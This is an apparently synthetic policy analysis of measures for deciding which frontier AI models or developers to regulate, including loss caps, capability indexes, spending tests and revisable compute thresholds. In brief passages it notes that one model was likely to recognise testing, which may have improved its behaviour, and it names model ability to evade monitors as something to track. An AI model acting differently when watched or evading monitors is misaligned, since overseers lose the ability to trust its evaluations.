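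Kaplan also objects that developers could make their loss look worse without much effect on the finished product's abilities, which are what customers pay for. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be very capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities that the developer has hidden.

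The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier use of reinforcement learning, which is riskier. As evidence, Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same post-training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, improved with the size of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. OpenAI worries about the opposite risk because, as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Four models are too few to show which risk is greater.

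Loss is also hard to compare between companies, as *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out on the day of the proposal. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, and shorter pieces are easier to predict. Suppose one model reads a 1,000-character passage as 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another reads it as 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.60. Both have a total loss of 180, so they predicted the passage equally well, but the second appears a third better. Dividing the total by characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

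Both companies would also have to use the same text, but OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared sample. It would have to stay secret, because a developer close to the limit could deliberately do worse on it by removing similar text from its training data. They still support the proposal but warn that developers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. If someone stole those algorithms or the limit ended, progress could quickly make up much of the lost time.

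### Capability indexes

A capability index measures the finished model, including whatever reinforcement learning has added. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose S-shaped curve comes from item response theory, a method also used to mark school exams. In simplified form, the index predicts a model's score on a test as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(A − D)))

where A is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The method finds the values of A, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of public notes on the method, explains that it can estimate ability from any subset of the tests. This weakens the complaint about cost, because a small firm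 could run a few ordinary tests instead of a full set of evaluations for hacking or biological weapons.

The formula also explains why the tests need replacing. Models five and six units above a test's difficulty score 99.3% and 99.8%, so the test barely separates them. Understanding AI describes how scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1, after which companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes a rival index, lists nine tests in the current version and more than a dozen retired "legacy" ones, including earlier versions of tests still in use.

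A threshold on the index would not have to fall as algorithms improved, because the index already measures ability. But officials would have to keep the scale consistent as the tests changed, and the index's scores are not very precise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That 6.9-point interval is wider than the 4-point spread among the leading models in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

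An average can also hide the ability that matters. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. A threshold of 165 on the average score would have covered Astra but not Fable, even though Fable was better at software engineering, the skill closer to hacking.

Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings but OpenAI's models at their public ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in those tests, one point below Opus 5.5, and the difference in settings could explain the gap. Kaplan argues that an index is harder to distort than loss, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. But a developer could sell a good product and still lower its score by testing it with little computation or poor instructions, so a law would have to specify the test conditions.

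The biggest drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists, so a duty to secure a model's weights during training can't depend on its score. Outsiders usually have to wait until release to test it. By December 2026, Anthropic was internally using an unreleased model that scored 186.3, nearly seven points above its best public one, and only the company could have reported that figure. *Epoch AI*, another page of the same public notes, adds that Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal tests and isn't directly comparable with the public one.

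Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside auditors with access similar to an employee's, who could test such models. Kaplan wants them to track three things besides loss: general ability, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These evaluators would make an index much more useful to a regulator, but a law would need another way to decide which companies have to admit them.

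### The size of the developer

Regulators could set a threshold for the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose covering any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their risky products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone has found a property of models that works better than compute, and they think compute is becoming too hard to define.

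A training compute threshold leaves some cases unclear. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so a legislator has to decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning after release, its training compute might include all the compute it uses to serve customers. And if a covered model invents a more efficient design, someone has to decide whether a small model built on that design is also covered. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in New York but not in California.

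Officials wouldn't have to answer most of these questions under a spending test. A company knows its budget before it starts a training run, and auditors already check its accounts, although separating AI research from a large firm's other work takes some judgement. A company that cuts its research budget to avoid the law would fall behind its competitors. It might instead divide the work among subsidiaries or have a partner pay for the chips, so the test would have to include the combined spending of related companies.

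A company-level law can also impose broader duties, covering theft of algorithms, sabotage by employees and models the company uses only internally. It would have covered Anthropic's 2026 models no matter how little compute they took to train, as long as Anthropic spent more than the limit.

The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it goes out of date faster than a compute threshold if the aim is to hold ability constant, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the cost of reaching a given ability. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year and price performance doubles every two years. A research programme that costs $1 billion today would cost about $56 million in two years, if the same savings applied to all of it. A small firm could repeat the work without being covered, and a firm that distils a stronger model could do so sooner. Spending thresholds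 are much better suited to regulating a few leading firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect only five to ten American firms to be at the frontier, and their proposal is meant to address new dangers that would appear there first.

Revenue, which California and New York use, is easier to verify than research spending but a worse guide to whether a developer can train a powerful model. A well-funded laboratory may train one before it sells anything, and a profitable software company may do very little research. Anthropic's framework can cover a laboratory without revenue because it applies to developers that pass either a revenue test or a spending test.

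### All the compute used for research

The final candidate still counts computation, but for the whole company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. A company would log every job on its chips in GPU-hours, convert the hours to their equivalent on a standard chip, and classify each job by whether it helped make AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, and most of the rest is idle.

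They would then cap the share used for capabilities research, for example at 15%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. Like Pachocki's limits, the cap is meant to slow development, whereas existing compute thresholds mostly trigger reporting and testing. But a law could also use the same disclosures to determine which companies it covers, such as any company whose research compute passed a fixed amount in a year.

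Such a trigger would close the gap that Kaplan described, in which a developer spends heavily on experiments and then needs relatively little compute for the final model. It would also make some loopholes irrelevant. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can hide much of a model's development if the rules leave out repeated computation and abandoned versions. A company-wide count includes all of that work, and nobody has to assign it to a particular model.

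Classifying research is harder because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities research. They would count any computing job that improves capabilities, including training on customers' conversations. This would make it harder for companies to relabel capabilities research as something else, but it would also put a good deal of safety research under the cap. A trigger could avoid the problem by counting all research, since a company that crossed it would only have to report.

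Neither version would stay accurate for long. Reducing the share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company doubled its stock of chips every year, its research compute would return to the original amount after about 25 months, and it would have better algorithms by then. A fixed trigger would also miss smaller companies as experiments became more efficient.

### The measures compared

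| Measure | When it is known | Who can check it | Cheapest way to distort it | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as a plan | Cloud providers, auditors | Move work outside the count | Better algorithms and data |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining; forecast earlier | Auditors with access to the model | Make predictions worse without harming the product | Better post-training |
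| Capability index | After training and testing | Outside testers, once they have access | Test with little effort | Tests that become too easy or leak |
| Research spending | Before the year starts, as a budget | Accountants | Divide spending among companies | Better algorithms, cheaper chips, inflation |
| Revenue | After the year ends | Accountants | Delay sales | Growth of the industry, inflation |
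| Research compute | As the company uses it | Auditors with access to the logs | Relabel jobs | Better algorithms |

No candidate measure is both easy to check in advance and unaffected by algorithmic efficiency. Loss and index scores are less affected by algorithmic progress because they measure the result of training, but checking them requires access to the model. Compute and spending can be checked from outside, early and with fairly little effort, but the capability a given amount produces keeps changing.

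Legislators can use more than one measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute and capability thresholds have different functions, and that compute should never decide whether a developer may go ahead with something dangerous. Research spending is the best of these measures for deciding which companies to supervise, because it is known early and expensive to evade. Within those companies, regulators can use a low compute threshold to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide which safeguards to require. A spending test would still miss a small firm with a capable model, so a law meant to cover dangerous abilities wherever they appear also needs a compute threshold that applies to everyone, which someone has to keep up to date.

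## How could a compute threshold be revised in practice?

Legislators have four main ways to keep a compute threshold up to date. They can require an agency to review it on fixed dates, tie it by formula to a published efficiency factor, set it relative to the largest current training run, or publish thresholds several years in advance, as NIST does for cryptographic key lengths. These methods differ most in what happens to the threshold if officials do nothing.

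| Procedure | Who decides | Evidence | How often | Direction | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review at fixed dates | An agency, or the legislature on its advice | Model counts, test scores, efficiency studies | Every 6 to 12 months | Either way | The number stays the same |
| Indexing | Legislators choose the formula; an official body publishes g | Compute and scores of many models | Yearly | Down while efficiency improves | The number stays the same, unless the law has a default factor |
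| Relative threshold | Legislators choose the distance | Compute of the largest run | At each new record, or on a set date | Up while the largest runs grow | The number stays the same until someone certifies a larger run |
| Published table | Legislators or an agency, years ahead | A forecast of g | Yearly steps | Usually down | The next step takes effect anyway |

### Review at fixed dates

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. Officials would consider how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and whether training has become more efficient. Efficiency is hard to measure at the scale of leading models, so the researchers ask whether regulators could fund their own ablation experiments. They also favour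 a permanent expert body that could call extra reviews between the scheduled ones.

The statute should state how often the threshold must be reviewed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US federal agencies, all of which said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Agencies were more likely to carry out a review when they had a clear deadline, such as "at least every X years".

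The main objection is that review gives officials power over whom a law covers. EU law lets legislators delegate only the non-essential parts of an act, and American courts expect Congress to give an agency a principle to follow. Giving officials this power has also met political resistance. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists removing that power among changes "to address opposition concerns". The final law instead requires a yearly report to the Legislature.

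Legislators mostly worry that an agency will stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots, or multiply the number of regulated models. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, think legislators can address this worry. A purpose clause could limit future updates to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. Legislators could also limit each change to the threshold to a factor of ten in either direction, which would leave room for most corrections.

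Revising a threshold quickly is a separate problem. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that Congress could authorise interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. An agency could then respond to a new training method within weeks.

Regular reviews also give lobbyists a date to prepare for. Erben and colleagues warn that companies may time their projects around a review, or disclose information selectively to influence the result. Arnold and Bernardo recommend that the law specify the data and criteria in advance. That wouldn't stop the lobbying, but an agency would find it harder to give in unnoticed if it had to publish its figures and reasons, even when it left the threshold unchanged.

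The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation maintain a federal definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly in consultation with industry. According to the article, Illinois is the third state to use California's 10^26 definition. The more states use that threshold, the more attractive it is to have a single federal body update it, because otherwise each legislature has to act separately.

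### Indexing to an efficiency factor

Under indexing, an official body publishes g for the past year, and the law requires the threshold to be divided by g. If the published g is 4, a threshold of 10^26 falls to 2.5 × 10^25 without a vote or a new rule.

A more ambitious version would adjust for each company's own methods. The agency would publish how much compute an ordinary developer needs for a given ability, and a company with better methods would have to report once it reached that ability, even if it used less compute. This would cover efficient developers directly, but each company would have to judge how its methods compare with the ordinary ones. The agency would also have to revise the baseline as other developers adopted the better methods.

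Both versions depend on which test anchors g, and lobbyists could easily make that choice their new target. Mertens and colleagues give two estimates of shared progress, 3.5 and 4.4 times a year, and using one instead of the other would change the threshold by a factor of two over three years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also points out that an index would ignore improvements in society's defences.

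An index built on public figures would miss the most efficient private training runs, so the official body would also need confidential figures. The law could limit the factor by which the threshold falls in any one year to between, say, 3 and 10. The database errors that once gave Scher a g of 200 would then have lowered the threshold tenfold at most. If the body published nothing, the law could apply the minimum factor automatically, so companies that wanted a high threshold would no longer benefit from delay.

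*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel run a broad set of tests and revise the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, instead of on a set date. The tests would only calibrate the compute threshold, so they wouldn't need to detect every possible danger, but the paper still recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose a similar way to adjust a different rule. The government would measure the ability of leading models and use the results to adjust how much compute companies must reserve for serving customers and for safety research.

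### A threshold relative to the leaders

Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. If the largest run took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25. Officials would need reliable figures for only a few very large runs, far less data than an index requires. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of this kind would also keep the number of newly covered models fairly steady.

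Developers would find it harder to plan. Suppose a company starts a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, expecting to be covered, and a competitor then finishes one of 1.5 × 10^27. The threshold rises to 1.5 × 10^26 and the first company is no longer covered, although its model is as capable as before. A leading developer could also reveal or conceal a large run to influence the threshold for everyone else. Officials could reduce both problems by setting the threshold once a year, counting only runs they had verified, and following the trend in large runs instead of the latest record.

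A relative threshold does not account for developers reaching the same ability with less compute, and there is no similar fix for this problem. Erben and colleagues consider it the most serious flaw. A relative threshold suits a law meant for monitoring a few leading developers, but a law about dangerous abilities would need something else alongside it.

A rule can also depend on a model's age. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model to automate AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The permitted level of ability would rise as newer models reached that age, and nobody would have to measure compute or efficiency. Such a rule can restrict how models are used, but it can't determine which new models need testing.

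### A published table with an emergency clause

With a table of future thresholds, developers know the threshold years ahead and officials have no revision deadline to miss. But legislators must commit to a forecast. If g, the factor by which algorithms become more efficient each year, is between 3 and 10, the right threshold after three years could be anywhere in a 37-fold range, so a binding number for that year would be little better than a guess.

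Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding threshold ranges for later years. Training runs usually take two to six months, so a developer with a firm threshold for the coming year and a range for the year after could plan most projects. In their example, the threshold rises to follow the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute, but the method works equally well for a falling threshold.

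They also mention emergency adjustments for unexpected breakthroughs and minimum gaps between ordinary changes. An emergency clause has to specify who may use it, what evidence they need and when the change expires. Without an expiry date, a hurried decision based on one faulty figure could last for years. The table also needs a rule for when to stop lowering the threshold. Otherwise, if efficiency gains slowed, the threshold would keep falling and bring in small developers for no reason.

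### One year at a hypothetical agency

An agency could combine these procedures. Suppose it reviews the threshold every year, publishes ranges for later years and can make emergency changes. It first chooses a reference ability, defined as one model's scores on a named set of tests. In January of the first year, the least compute known to reach that ability is 10^26 operations.

The agency's low estimate of g is 3 and its high estimate is 10. Since 10 is also Epoch AI's best guess, progress could well be faster than the high estimate. The agency therefore adds a margin of 3, which also allows for errors in compute figures and for unpublished methods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* supports such a buffer because improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. A margin of 3 is below that range, but the agency counts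 a developer's own post-training toward the total.

It then sets two thresholds, each calculated for the end of the year so that it still works in December:

- **Testing threshold:** 10^26 / 3 = 3.3 × 10^25 operations.
- **Notice threshold:** 10^26 / (10 × 3) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A developer above the notice threshold only has to file paperwork. Erben and colleagues recommend an initial notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. They also recommend that developers calculate compute in two ways, from the chips and hours used and from the model's parameters and data, because a large difference between the results suggests a mistake or a false report. The agency also requires developers to submit the finished model's scores on the reference tests.

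The developer of a model above the testing threshold must also protect the model's weights, report incidents and let outsiders test it for dangerous abilities. Any restrictions depend on the test results. For a model between the two thresholds, the developer has these heavier duties only if the model's scores match the reference ability.

If the number of covered models doubles with each tenfold reduction in the threshold, as in Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, about 115 models would be above the testing threshold and about 230 above the notice threshold by the end of 2028. Many of those would be old models. Erben and colleagues warn that lowering a threshold can have this effect and mention a development-date condition as a remedy. The agency therefore applies each new threshold only to training runs that start after it publishes the threshold.

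In September the agency publishes draft numbers for the following year, and in November it settles them. Suppose the notices show that a developer has reached the reference ability with 2 × 10^25 operations. That model was below the testing threshold, but its developer had to file a notice, and its scores then triggered the heavier duties. The required compute has fallen fivefold, which is between the low and high estimates, so the agency keeps both and recalculates from the new starting point:

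| | Least known compute | Testing threshold | Notice threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Year 2 | 2 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

The thresholds could also rise. If outside testers kept finding that models at the reference level were harmless, the agency would choose a higher reference ability and recalculate from the compute needed to reach it. Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold only as a last resort, after trying other kinds of regulation. But they assumed that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, and Anthropic's December disclosure makes that assumption much less safe.

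### When a capable model turns up below both thresholds

Suppose that in June of the first year, before any review, a company reveals that it reached the reference ability with 2 × 10^24 operations. Its model is below both thresholds, so the company never filed a notice.

The agency's quickest response is to designate the model individually, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. This applies the heavier duties to the model without changing either threshold. The agency then checks the company's compute figure. If the company left out compute for synthetic data and the true total was 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the model was above the notice threshold. In that case the company broke the rules, and the thresholds don't need an emergency change.

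If the figure is right, the agency has to find out whether other developers could do the same. A model distilled from a much larger one may be hard to reproduce without access to its teacher. If the saving came from a training method that is likely to spread, the agency uses its emergency power. Half the year is left, so it divides 2 × 10^24 by the square root of each estimate of g, and applies the margin of 3 to the notice threshold as before:

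- The testing threshold falls to 2 × 10^24 / 1.7, or about 1.2 × 10^24.
- The notice threshold falls to 2 × 10^24 / (3.2 × 3), or about 2.1 × 10^23.

The required compute has fallen 50-fold in six months. If that rate continued, g would be 2,500. The agency shouldn't extrapolate from one model, so it treats the fall as a single jump and doesn't change its estimates of g until it has more data. The emergency numbers take effect immediately, before public comment, and expire in January unless the regular review confirms them. Developers with training runs already under way file a notice but keep the old testing threshold, unless their models' scores match the reference ability.

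All of this depends on someone revealing the model. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The agency could also run its reference tests on every prominent new model, whatever its compute, but it couldn't test models that companies kept private.

The emergency notice threshold would reach much smaller developers, since 2.1 × 10^23 operations cost about $150,000 at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. David Sacks's complaint about start-ups would be reasonable if all of them had to pay for outside tests. Arnold and Bernardo recommend lighter requirements for small organisations, such as reporting without evaluations, and a way to exempt a model that has been in use for months without contributing to a serious risk. Exempting small companies completely would be riskier. *The California Report on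 Frontier AI Policy* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model.

### Where the number gets too low

If an agency keeps lowering a threshold to track a fixed level of ability, the threshold will eventually cover computers that nobody can supervise. The table shows how soon the agency's original thresholds would fall to three possible floors. The shorter time in each range assumes a g of 10, and the longer time assumes a g of 3.

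| Floor | Cost of a run that size | Notice threshold reaches it after | Testing threshold reaches it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $700,000 | 0.5 to 1.1 years | 1.5 to 3.2 years |
| 10^23 | $70,000 | 1.5 to 3.2 years | 2.5 to 5.3 years |
| 10^22 | $7,000 | 2.5 to 5.3 years | 3.5 to 7.4 years |

A single A100 chip can perform 10^22 operations in about a year at its rated speed, and a small university cluster can do it in a few weeks. Some academic projects are affected much earlier. Apertus, which Swiss universities trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, is already above the agency's first notice threshold.

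Enforcement would probably fail before the paperwork became unmanageable. A cloud company can notice a customer renting thousands of chips for months, but a $7,000 job looks like any other, so the agency would have to rely on developers to report themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes widespread "null compliance" under an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute-based governance will become infeasible once one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

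In some fields the limit is much closer. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less compute than a leading language model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says some specialised fields may need too little compute for a threshold to be practical.

The agency can prepare by setting a floor, such as 10^24 FLOP, and covering models trained with less compute only if they meet a second condition. The most useful condition would be scoring at or above the reference ability. Nobody would know the score before training, but early warning matters less for a run that costs a few thousand dollars and takes a few weeks. The agency would still need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

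Another possible condition is how many people use the model. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Reach is easy to observe for a commercial service but hard to measure for an open-weight model, and a condition based on it would miss a dangerous model that only one group uses.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends letting policymakers replace the measure as well as change its value. In the table, the notice threshold would reach a floor of 10^24 within about 13 months even if g were 3, so the agency would have to develop its second condition during the first year.
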